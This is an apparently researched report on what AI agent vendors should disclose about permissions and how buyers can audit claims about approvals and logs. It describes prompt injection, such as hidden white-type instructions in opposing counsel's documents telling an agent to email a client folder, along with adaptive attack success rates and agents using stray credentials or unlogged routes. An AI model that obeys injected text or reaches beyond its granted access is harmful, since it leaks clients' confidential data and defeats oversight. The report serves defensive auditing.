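# What AI agent vendors should disclose about permission architecture, and how to verify it

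## What an AI agent's permissions are, and what vendors tell buyers now

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it call tools and act with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text for a person to read, an agent can also open files, change records, send mail or buy things. To do this, it needs access to someone else's accounts, usually those of the person or company that bought it. The buyer provides this access by connecting mailboxes, file stores and other services. The agent's permission architecture determines what it may do with that access. It consists of the identities the agent acts under, the scope of each permission (the actions and resources it covers), the points where a person must approve an action, the software that enforces the limits, the means of ending access, and the logs.

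Buyers can see little of an agent's permissions from outside. Two products can show the same "connect your mailbox" button even though one can email only a single address and the other can email anyone.

A hypothetical document agent at a law firm reads one client's folder, summarises it and emails the summary. A mistake by even this small product could be serious, because the firm owes the client confidentiality, the folder contains papers written by the other side, and nobody can reliably recall an email.

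### One email, from request to delivery

A lawyer asks an AI agent to summarise a folder and send the result to the client. The email then passes through six points where something could stop it.

1. The application passes the request to the harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls and usually writes its log. The application can check whether this lawyer may use the agent at all, and for this client.
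2. The harness combines the request with the vendor's standing instructions and the text of the folder, and feeds all of it to the model. The model cannot send anything. It produces a structured piece of text that proposes a tool call, with a recipient, a subject and a body. Its training may lead it to refuse a bad request, but only with some probability.
3. The harness reads the proposed call and either runs it or does not. Ordinary code can compare the recipient with a list here, or pause and show the lawyer the draft.
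4. The connector, the link through which the agent reaches an outside service, turns the call into a request in the mail service's format. A connector that can save drafts and has no send function ends the matter here, whatever the model proposed.
5. The connector attaches an access token, a short string that the mail service accepts as proof of permission. An authorization server, separate from the agent, issued that token earlier and could have refused it or narrowed its scope.
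6. The mail service checks that the token is valid and covers sending. It can also apply the firm's own rules, such as a ban on attachments to outside addresses. Then it sends the message and writes its own record of having done so.

The vendor usually controls the harness and the connector, and can change both in an update. The authorization server and the mail service keep working as before even if the agent goes wrong, so their checks are more reliable, but they tend to be coarse. A scope that allows "send mail" normally allows mail to anybody, so a limit to one recipient has to come from the harness or from a rule in the mail system. Similarly, if the token permits reading whatever the lawyer can read, and the lawyer can open four hundred client folders, the agent's effective permission (what it can do once all grants, user rights and policies are combined) covers all four hundred unless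 something else limits it to one.

### Tokens, protocols and hidden instructions

The token in the example follows OAuth, an open standard for giving software limited access to an account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with giving outside programs a password instead. The program had to store the password, it gained far more access than its job needed, and the owner could not revoke one program's access without revoking access for all of them.

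With OAuth, the lawyer doesn't give the agent a password. The vendor's software, which the standard calls the "client", sends the lawyer's browser to the authorization server. The lawyer signs in there and agrees to the scopes offered, such as "read files" and "send mail". The server returns a code, which the software exchanges for an access token and then presents that token with every request. The permission behind the token is a grant, though Hardt uses "authorization grant" for the credential that the software exchanges for the token, here the code. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token. When the access token stops working, the software sends the refresh token to the authorization server, never to the mail service, to get a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. The connection can therefore last for months even if each access token lasts only an hour.

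A buyer therefore learns little about an agent's permissions from a vendor's statement that it "uses OAuth". NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that moving to modern protocols does not by itself fix overly broad access, and that anyone who obtains an ordinary long-lived token can use it. Many deployments don't even use these protocols. According to NIST, giving agents personal or company credentials has become common. When an agent signs in with the lawyer's password, the mail service records its actions as if they were the lawyer's.

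Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP as a consistent way for AI systems to discover and use external tools, data and services. MCP relies on OAuth for permissions. Under its specification, a protected MCP server accepts access tokens just as the mail service does in the example. The specification does not cover how the authorization server works internally. The version dated 28 July 2026 included what the MCP project calls "authorization hardening". If another company runs an MCP server between the agent and the mail service, that server needs its own credential to send mail, and the scope of that credential matters to a buyer as much as the scope of the agent's.

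Least privilege is the security rule that a program should hold no more permission than its task requires. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of an agent's components and their risks, treats it as the upper limit on what an agent may do and proposes that permissions adapt to each request within that limit. The rule is easy to apply to the document agent, which only needs to read one folder and write to one address. It is much harder to apply to a general assistant. Booth and colleagues, in a paper proposing a NIST project on the subject, ask the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. On the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), NCCoE offers a summary of the comments received and still asks for more.

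Sandboxing means running an agent, or the code it writes, inside a closed-off environment such as a container with little or no network access. If the document agent runs a script to convert an old file format, a sandbox keeps a faulty script from damaging the firm's other machines. It doesn't stop the email, because that goes out through the connector with a valid token.

That is also why permissions struggle to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Opposing counsel's disclosure bundle might contain an instruction in white type to send the whole folder to a certain address. The model receives this instruction in the same stream of text as the lawyer's request. If it complies, the lawyer is still authorised, the tool is on the list, the token is genuine and its scope covers sending. Of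 the six checks above, only those on the recipient or the contents could catch the problem. An honest mistake can pass the same checks. Google gives the example of an agent that emails the wrong "Mike".

### Who needs the facts, and where they look now

The firm's security team has to decide whether to connect the product, which scopes to allow, and which rules to add in its own mail system. Each day, the lawyer makes the smaller decisions of whether to hand over a task and whether to click "approve" on a draft. An auditor compares a company's statements with its records, and so needs to know which records exist and which system wrote them. A regulator must decide what every vendor should have to disclose and, after a leak, work out whose control failed. The agent also uses outside services, which may have no contract with anyone involved. A website's operator, for example, has to decide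 whether to serve or block a request, and it helps to know that an agent sent it and whose agent it was.

For now, buyers mostly read three kinds of document. A security whitepaper is a vendor's account of how it protects its product, or intends to. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, for example, Díaz and Olive (2025) call the framework they present "aspirational". A SOC 2 report is an attestation, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on a company's statements about its controls. A system card is a developer's published document on how it tested a model or product and what it found.

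### The 2025 AI Agent Index

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined what vendors publish about 30 prominent agents: 12 chat products, 5 agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. They selected these from 95 candidates, requiring each to be publicly available, highly autonomous, general-purpose, and either popular or made by a large or prominent developer. Seven annotators filled in 45 fields for each agent, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. They used only public information and ran no tests. The developers had four weeks to send corrections; 23% replied in some form, and four offered substantive comments.

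This method limits what readers can conclude from the counts. A safeguard may exist even where the annotators "found none", because it may not be described publicly. When they did find one, a vendor had usually described it, but nobody had tested it.

| What the annotators looked for | Count |
|---|---|
| Safety fields with no public information | 135 of 240 |
| Agents with no published internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
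| Agents with no information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |
| Agents with a system card of their own | 4 of 30 |
| Agents with documented sandboxing or a virtual machine | 9 of 30 |
| Agents with a documented way to pause or stop them | 20 of 30 |
| Agents with a bug bounty or another channel for reporting flaws | 18 of 30 |
| Agents with known incidents or reported security concerns | 8 of 30 |

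The 240 safety fields cover eight questions about each of 30 agents. Business platforms, the group closest to the law firm's purchase, had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Four agents (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) run autonomously but had no documented stop control, and on some business platforms the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Some of the study's figures are reported inconsistently. The University of Cambridge press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives five agents with known incidents, while the paper names eight. The paper gives the number of agent-specific system cards as two in one passage but lists four in its findings: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

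Even a filled field can contain very little information, as entries average 14 words. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with something in all eight safety fields. The entry that Staufer and colleagues reprint for it is specific about approval and containment: the product asks before it edits files or runs commands, and it can write only inside the folder where the user started it. But the entry refers to the system card for Opus 4.5, the underlying model, for the risks evaluated, the internal results and the outside testing. That card is relevant because it has a section on agentic misuse and a test of tool use, but a buyer would also want results for the harness, which is separate software.

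The Index also covers permissions only in part. Its fields include approval requirements, stop controls, the tools an agent can use to change things, and how users can watch it work. No field covers the scopes or lifetimes of the agent's tokens, or which system writes the log. The Index also excludes specialised products, including legal ones, so a law firm would not find its document agent there. The AI Agent Index website still presents the 2025 edition, a snapshot of 31 December 2025, as current.

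Staufer and colleagues look at three products more closely, and comparing these is more useful to a buyer than the totals. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent worked in a hosted virtual computer with limited network access, asked for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, and had its own system card. It was the only one of the 30 agents that signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. Six others sent requests that looked like they came from a person's browser.

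Perplexity's browser, Comet, worked on its own once the user had given it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, no third-party testing and no description of a sandbox. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but did not say how it had evaluated Comet or what the results were. The public learned more about Comet's defences from outside researchers than from Perplexity. During 2025, these researchers reported several injection flaws in Comet, including attacks that pulled data out of connected services.

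HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, is the closest of the three to the law firm's case. It had many compliance documents, including SOC 2, and reported a penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break in) by PacketLabs, but gave no methodology or results. Approval was on by default when a customer set up an action, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, could run without it. Tool permissions and user roles limited the agents, and HubSpot left rules about content to the customer. A firm that built its document agent on such a platform would have to write its own rule about who may receive the summary and check whether the rule holds when the agent starts automatically at night.

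## What makes a vendor's claim checkable

Suppose the vendor of the law firm's document agent promises that "a person approves every external email". The firm cannot check this promise as it stands, because it doesn't specify what counts as approval, whether it covers emails the agent sends automatically at night, or which log an auditor would check.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, start from the same sentence and set out what it lacks. They call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

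- the policy the agent's actions must meet, and its version
- the actions and the period the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the checker must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" is not checkable, whatever the logs contain. A checkable claim must name the writer of each record, because a record's value as evidence depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

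The approach comes from auditing. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for checking statements other than historical accounts, requires auditors to ask before accepting work whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. According to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, the report's intended users must also have access to the criteria. A vendor that kept its approval policy secret from buyers would therefore not meet this requirement. For AI, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had already examined how developers can make claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy that other parties can assess. Zhao and colleagues apply that concern to one claim about one deployed agent.

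An auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The verdict is "contradicted" when the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as a grant that nobody issued, the log that should hold it must be complete for the relevant period. The verdict is "supported" when there is evidence that the records capture every action covered by the claim and that each of those actions conforms to the policy. Otherwise the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled the matter. A single missing field can make a claim undecidable. For example, an auditor cannot check a rule about recipients using a log with no recipient field. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, shows that if a log's format omits a field that a policy depends on,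 nobody can check that policy, however many events the log holds.

What a record can show also depends on when it is made. Evidence of a configuration, such as a screenshot of a settings page with approval switched on, can be collected before the agent runs and shows what the agent could do. A record of the steps so far can reveal a breach but cannot show that none will follow. Only the finished record can show what the agent did over the whole period.

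Zhao and colleagues apply the method to six claims that companies often make about their agents.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Run records identify the same versions of the model, tool definitions, approval gate and execution policy as those in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
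| "Every external action is logged" | The agent's log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission" | The authorization server holds a user-approved grant that covers each action and its details and was valid at the time | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
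| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy version in force, applied to the action and approval records above | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a comparison with a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is really tamper-proof, and any event that no second record covers |
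| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions" | A named version, a repeatable run, and results for each data source next to a trivial baseline | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

### One month of email

The paper's worked case is about a firm with a document agent much like the law firm's. Zhao and colleagues constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case shows how to apply the method but does not test it.

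The firm's policy, P-7, is in its third version. Each email that sends an attachment to an outside address must be covered by a grant from the authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. The claim is that every such email the agent sent in March 2026 met P-7. Three logs hold relevant evidence: the agent's own, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

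This claim is narrower than "a person approves every external email". P-7 does not apply if an agent pastes a confidential summary into the body of a message and attaches nothing, and the law firm's agent could easily work that way. When a vendor makes a promise more precise, a buyer should check which cases it no longer covers.

In State A, the auditor has only the configuration. It lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. The auditor can determine what the agent is allowed to do but can't check the March claim, because the configuration doesn't contain any emails.

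State B adds the logs for one email of 4 March. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user approved a grant for this recipient and this attachment. The gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with a matching hash it had computed itself, and the agent's log lists the same grant. This email met P-7. Verifying the claim for the whole month still requires a match for every other delivery.

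In State C, an email with an attachment went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm it in the chat window, but does not identify a grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it. This one email contradicts the claim for all of March. AIMS, a working draft that replaced *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* from the IETF (the internet standards body), supports distinguishing the click from the grant. It says such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Still, the user may well have seen the email and wanted to send it. The vendor's original sentence could therefore be true of this email even though the precise claim is false, because P-7 defines approval more strictly. A buyer and a vendor need to agree on that definition before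 the check, or they will argue about it afterwards.

In State D, the agent's log entry for an email names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The verdict is therefore undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. As *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) puts it, "a missing record is not a record of absence". The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. This is fair to an honest operator, but it gives an operator with something to hide a reason to lose the log. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation. A buyer could settle the point by contract, for instance by treating more than a few undecidable emails as a breach.

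The agent's log in State E is signed and passes every integrity check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. No grant matches the fourth email, but P-7 covers only what the agent sent, so the verdict on that email is undecidable until a record shows who sent it. Having the gateway record which program sent each message would fix this. Otherwise, a firm whose agent signs in as the lawyer will face this problem whenever the two logs disagree.

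### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

Some of these verdicts have to be "undecidable", as Zhao and colleagues show in a short proof. They consider complete histories of a period, including the records each one leaves behind. They call a decision rule sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Suppose two histories leave identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. The rule's verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

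For example, suppose the agent sends emails *a* and *b* with valid grants and email *c* without one, and its log omits *c*. The log would be identical if the agent had never sent *c*, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether *c* was sent. The reviewer can tell from the gateway's log, which records *c*.

Three conditions for a "supported" verdict follow from this. The first is that an independent record must cover the agent's actions. If the agent could have committed a further violation without changing any record outside its control, no sound rule can return "supported". An auditor therefore compares the agent's log with the gateway's, looking for deliveries the agent didn't log and logged deliveries the gateway didn't record. Agent products rarely come with a second record. In all sixteen frameworks that *Hearsay* (2026) audits, only the harness writes the record.

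Approval has to cover the action's arguments, the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient and attachment. If only the vendor's software recorded the approval, or if the independent record omits the recipient, the evidence would look the same whether or not anyone approved this particular email. The AIMS draft also falls short here, because its minimum audit fields include the action requested but not its arguments.

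The remaining condition is completeness, which vendors can easily confuse with integrity. A signature shows who vouched for the entries in a log. A hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, exposes later edits if an outside party holds a checkpoint. Neither reveals an event that the harness never recorded. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for agent records, partly addresses this by having separate witness software number the events on each channel, so that an omission leaves a visible gap. Completeness still has to be assumed for any channel that no witness monitors.

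A claim is easier to contradict than to support. One authenticated email and a complete log of grants are enough to contradict it, but supporting it takes records that would have exposed any violation. The three conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, because a vendor could meet all of them and still have an agent that can send data by a route nobody records.

Zhao and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that a signed, tamper-evident log is enough, and they answer it with the proof about completeness. The second is that a person should approve every action separately. They respond that this may encourage people to click through whatever the machine proposes, and that an approval for a defined batch remains checkable. That reply is plausible, but they offer no measurements for it. The third is that the law already requires logging. Article 12 of the EU AI Act does require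 high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, but it does not name the records or writers that would settle a given claim.

### What the proofs take for granted

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends asking which property a piece of evidence supports, what mechanism it uses, what trust assumptions it depends on, and which threat it addresses. The trust assumptions in the March case are strong.

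The gateway's log is evidence of coverage only if every external email must pass through the gateway. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists the routes such a gateway has to cover: retries, alternate credentials, direct calls to a service's programming interface, commands run in a shell, and background workers. Developers can overestimate their own coverage. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway inside an operating system, withdraws an earlier claim that 123 paths were "100% mediated". A later measurement found 59 paths, of which the gateway covered 43. The law firm can run a partial test by blocking the gateway and asking the agent to send a harmless message. If the message arrives, another route exists. If it doesn't, the firm has ruled out only the routes the agent tried. The test also doesn't cover ways of sharing files without email, such as creating a public link.

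The model also assumes that independent writers record accurately what passes through them, which checking the records cannot establish. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) tests automatic checks on records of decisions and concludes that a false record passes every one. It also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. In the March case, the firm's identity team supplies the grant log and its IT department supplies the delivery log. Both are independent of the vendor, so the firm can use them to check the vendor. But if a client suspects the firm itself, all three logs come from the firm under suspicion. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an audit's independence and publishing the grades with the opinion, which would at least disclose this lack of independence.

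Another assumption is that the vendor may leave actions out of its log but never adds false ones. State C depends on this assumption because people and the agent share the mail account. The auditor cannot tell from the gateway alone that the agent sent the email to the press, so they rely on the agent's own log entry. Faulty software could write such an entry for an email that a person sent.

Finally, the model treats an approval from a signed-in account as the account holder's own. If the agent has the lawyer's password, it could approve its own grants, and the server would record those approvals as the lawyer's. A firm should find out how the agent signs in before relying on any approval log.

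### Two marketing sentences, rewritten

Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, a help page for its Work agent, promises that "Nothing important happens in a connected tool without you signing off on it." The page says Work asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything, but it also describes an "Always allow" option that lets Work use a function without asking again. So a lawyer who once chose "Always allow" for sending mail could be said to have signed off on a later email that nobody looked at.

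Salesforce advertises a monitoring product that gives customers "a detailed log of every action an agent takes". The same sentence mentions two kinds of activity, API calls and code in Salesforce's own language, Apex. A buyer would have to ask whether "every action" includes anything else. Salesforce supplies both the agent platform and the log.

For the law firm's document agent, the two promises could become these claims:

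| | Approval | Logging |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | Version 1: a signed-in lawyer approves the recipient, text and attachments of each email before it goes out; "Always allow" does not count | Version 1: the log has an entry for each email with its time, recipient, attachment hash and agent version |
| Actions and period | Every email the agent sends outside the firm in January 2027 | Every email the agent sends outside the firm in January 2027 |
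| Records and writers | Approvals, from the firm's authorization server; deliveries and the program that sent them, from the firm's mail gateway | Log entries, from the vendor; deliveries and the program that sent them, from the firm's mail gateway |
| Contradicted if | The gateway shows an email from the agent, and a complete approval log holds no approval for it | The gateway shows an email from the agent, and the vendor's complete export has no entry for it, or an entry that lacks a required field |
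| Supported if | Every delivery has a matching approval, and the agent has no other way to send mail | Every delivery has a matching entry, and the agent has no other way to send mail |
| Undecidable if | Neither condition holds | Neither condition holds |

The approval claim is hard for the firm to check. With an ordinary "send mail" permission, the authorization server records one broad grant and nothing about individual emails, so the firm can't tell whether the claim is true unless another system outside the vendor's control records each approval. A vendor can't fix this alone, but it can tell buyers whether its product works with such a system.

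Some vendors already come closer to a checkable statement. Anthropic's permissions guide for its Chrome extension lists three actions that still need explicit approval after a user has chosen to always allow actions on a site: downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information and granting authorizations. The list defines most of what the approval requirement covers, though "potentially sensitive" would need a definition. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) states that actions that change data require human approval by default, and that an agent's builder can alter this. Knowing the default is useful, but to learn how its own agent works, the firm would need the agent's actual configuration, and then the run records.

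### How many clean trials are enough

Both rewritten claims cover every email, but a busy firm may only have time to check a sample. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss sampling, though a simple rule applies when the checker finds no failures.

Suppose each email has the same probability *p* of going out without approval, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* emails is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a robotics survey that uses the same formula, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 clean trials are enough for a bound of 1%. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. *Probability of adverse events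 that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, traces the 3/*n* rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

An auditor who draws 300 emails at random from the gateway's log and finds an approval for each can report, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% lacked one. The sample can't show that every email was approved. If the agent sends 2,000 emails a month, almost 20 could still have lacked approval. The sample has to come from the gateway's log because the agent's own log would omit any emails the agent didn't record.

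The same arithmetic applies to tests before purchase, such as 300 attempts to make the agent send a file to the wrong person. But these trials are often not independent, because testers tend to write a few templates and vary the wording, and an agent that resists one version will probably resist the next. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of trials per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 12 templates of 25 trials each and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 3.4%. If all the trials in a template always gave the same result, there would be only 12 independent trials and a bound of 22%. The correction is approximate, but a buyer needs to know the number of templates to interpret a vendor's report of "no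 failures in 300 tests".

The bound also applies only to the mix of cases the testers used. Three hundred clean runs on short, tidy folders do not bound the failure rate for folders full of scanned exhibits from the other side, unless there is reason to think the agent handles both alike.

The rule doesn't work against an attacker who adapts. Someone who tries a hundred hidden instructions, changing each in response to the last, has run one trial by Kaur's count, and for one trial the formula gives an upper bound of 95%, which is almost no information. An unsuccessful campaign can still be good evidence if the testers also show that their method usually breaks an agent known to be vulnerable and rarely breaks a sound one. In Kaur's illustration, the method breaks a vulnerable agent 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that the agent is vulnerable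 by a factor of nine.

Just as a vendor's claim about approvals has to specify the policy, a claim about resistance to prompt injection has to specify the attacker's budget and whether the attacker could adapt. Both affect how often attacks succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that rely on special prompting and found that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

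## Scope: what the agent can reach and what enforces the limit

A vendor might say that its document agent "only has permission to read files and send email". The word "permission" can mean four different things here:

- what the firm granted: the two scopes, "read files" and "send mail", that the lawyer accepted when connecting the product
- what is effective: reading all 400 client folders that the lawyer can open, and emailing anyone
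- what the task needs: reading one folder and emailing one client
- what the agent used: say, 31 files from one folder and four emails in March

The vendor's sentence describes only the grant. The firm should mainly compare the effective permission with what the task needs, because a mistake or an attack can use anything the agent is able to do. The record of use can be falsely reassuring, since an agent that opened one folder in March can still open the other 399 in April.

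An agent's effective permissions can also be broader than those the user granted. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser. They found no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent freely did things in it that needed permission elsewhere, such as opening Gmail. They also cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found a mismatch between the authorizations users select and the broader ones that take effect.

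Stray passwords have the same effect. NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. If the client's folder contains a note with the password to a data room, the document agent may be able to enter it, even though no consent screen mentioned the data room.

### Whose rights the agent uses

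The agent's effective permissions depend heavily on the identity it works under. Suppose the firm has 3,000 client folders and the lawyer can open 400 of them.

| The agent uses | What it can read | Who appears in the file service's log |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's rights, through OAuth | 400 folders, unless the scope or another rule narrows this | The lawyer, and perhaps the program |
| The lawyer's password | 400 folders, and it can also change or delete whatever the lawyer can | The lawyer |
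| An account of its own | Whatever the firm gives that account, ideally one folder | The agent |
| A shared service account | All 3,000 folders, if another program on the account needs them | The shared account |

With OAuth, the agent can do only what both the scope and the lawyer's own rights allow, so the same product has different effective permissions for each person who connects it. If the managing partner can open every folder in the firm, the managing partner's agent can too, if the scope allows it.

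A shared service account has the permissions needed by every program that uses it. Reusing one saves the IT department from creating another account, but a document agent that shares an account with billing software receives access that only the billing software needs. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, writes that organisations typically set agents up as if they were human users, shared service accounts or "stateless workloads" (ordinary background programs).

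Kalyanasundaram, of the software company WSO2, argues for giving each agent its own identity and an accountable owner. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, makes this a requirement of its model, and NIST recommends it. A separate identity makes the logs clearer and lets the firm withdraw the agent's access without affecting the lawyer's. But the agent's access can still be broad. A firm that wants every lawyer to use the same agent might give the agent's account access to all 3,000 folders.

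NIST has not finished its guidance on agent identity. In the February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked which details an agent's identity should include, whether it should last only for one task, and how to bind it to a person's identity. They limited the proposed project to agents inside organisations, excluding those from untrusted outside sources. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST published a second post in its series on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three co-authors (2026), on 27 October. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratories. A vendor that claims to follow NIST on agent identity should therefore say which document it means.

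### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request and misuses it on that person's behalf. Suppose the document agent has its own account with access to every client folder. A trainee whom the firm has barred from one case because of a conflict of interest asks the agent to summarise that case's folder. The request is valid and the agent's account may read the folder, so the file service returns the files. The trainee then reads a summary of documents they could not open themselves.

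To prevent this, the agent should return only what both it and the person asking may see. The file service or the connector then has to know who asked, which is difficult when the agent runs on a schedule and no one has made a request. The problem is harder when an agent combines several sources into one answer. Booth and colleagues ask how to decide whether the user may see the combined result, but they don't propose an answer.

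Public-facing agents are especially exposed because they serve people the operator has no reason to trust. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent that users could use to carry out malicious actions. They also cite a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts.

Prompt injection is a similar problem in which the request really comes from whoever wrote the document. Checking the lawyer's rights doesn't help, so the firm has to limit the recipients or the contents.

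### How fine the limit is

The coarsest limit allows or blocks a whole service, such as the firm's mail system. A finer limit applies to individual tools, and could let the agent send mail but not delete it. A limit on resources could restrict the agent to one client's folder. The finest limits apply to a tool call's arguments, such as an email's recipient.

Each finer limit blocks something the coarser one allows. An agent that can read only one folder can still email that folder's contents to a journalist, so the firm needs a resource limit on reading and an argument limit on sending. Ordinary OAuth scopes are often too coarse to set either limit. NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets software request more detailed permissions. A vendor should state whether its product uses the extension, which works only if the mail and file services also support it.

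Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. For example, a firm might want to stop the agent from emailing anyone outside the firm once it has read the other side's documents. Information flow control can enforce this by giving data and tools labels such as private or public, and blocking private data from going to a public tool. Such a rule needs software that keeps a record of what the agent has read.

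### Why the enforcer matters as much as the rule

Take the rule "email only this client's address". The firm or the vendor could put it in four places, listed here from the most reliable to the least:

- The outside service. The firm's mail gateway rejects any other recipient, whatever happens to the vendor's software.
- Ordinary code in the harness or connector. It compares the address with a list and gives the same result every time, until the vendor changes it.
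- A second model. It reads the proposed email and judges whether it complies. It can also judge rules that code can't easily express, such as "include nothing privileged", but it sometimes gets them wrong.
- The agent itself. The rule is a sentence in its instructions, and the model that might make the mistake is also the one that has to prevent it.

A small error rate matters when someone is trying to cause errors. If a second model misses 1% of forbidden emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one through. Code that compares two addresses would stop all 100 if it were correct. It might stop none if it were faulty, but a tester can usually find the fault and expect a repair to last.

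The ranking has exceptions. One research system, AC4A, leaves enforcement to functions that outside tool providers write, and Michael and Roesner note that those functions may use AI. A buyer should therefore ask what performs the check, even when the vendor says "the service enforces it".

### Twenty-one proposals and five products

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems for setting agents' permissions, all from 2024 to 2026. Eight were described in peer-reviewed papers and twelve in preprints, and one was an open-source project. They began with 30 candidates and dropped those that covered only models without tools, described no concrete system or applied one policy to every user. They focused on rules that individual users can set. A product-wide rule that passport details may go only to recognised airlines, for example, doesn't suit someone who books through a specialist travel service,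 or someone who never wants to share those details.

Their taxonomy has three parts. Specification is how the user states a rule, whether in plain language, from a menu or in code. Derivation is how the software turns the user's choice into an internal rule, and enforcement is how it detects violations. The distinction is useful because a rule can go wrong before it is enforced. If the lawyer writes "only email the client" and a model translates this into "allow any address at the client's company", the agent can still email the wrong department even if enforcement is perfect.

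Michael and Roesner found three recurring aims in the literature. Of the 21 systems they reviewed, twelve try to save the user effort, for instance by predicting a policy from the request. Eleven express their rules in formal terms, such as typed languages or logic. Twelve enforce rules deterministically, a category that includes asking the user. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieves all three aims, and that AC4A and PRUDENTIA come closest. However, they list a different system, FORGE, under all three and don't explain what it lacks, so existing systems may be closer to achieving all three than they suggest.

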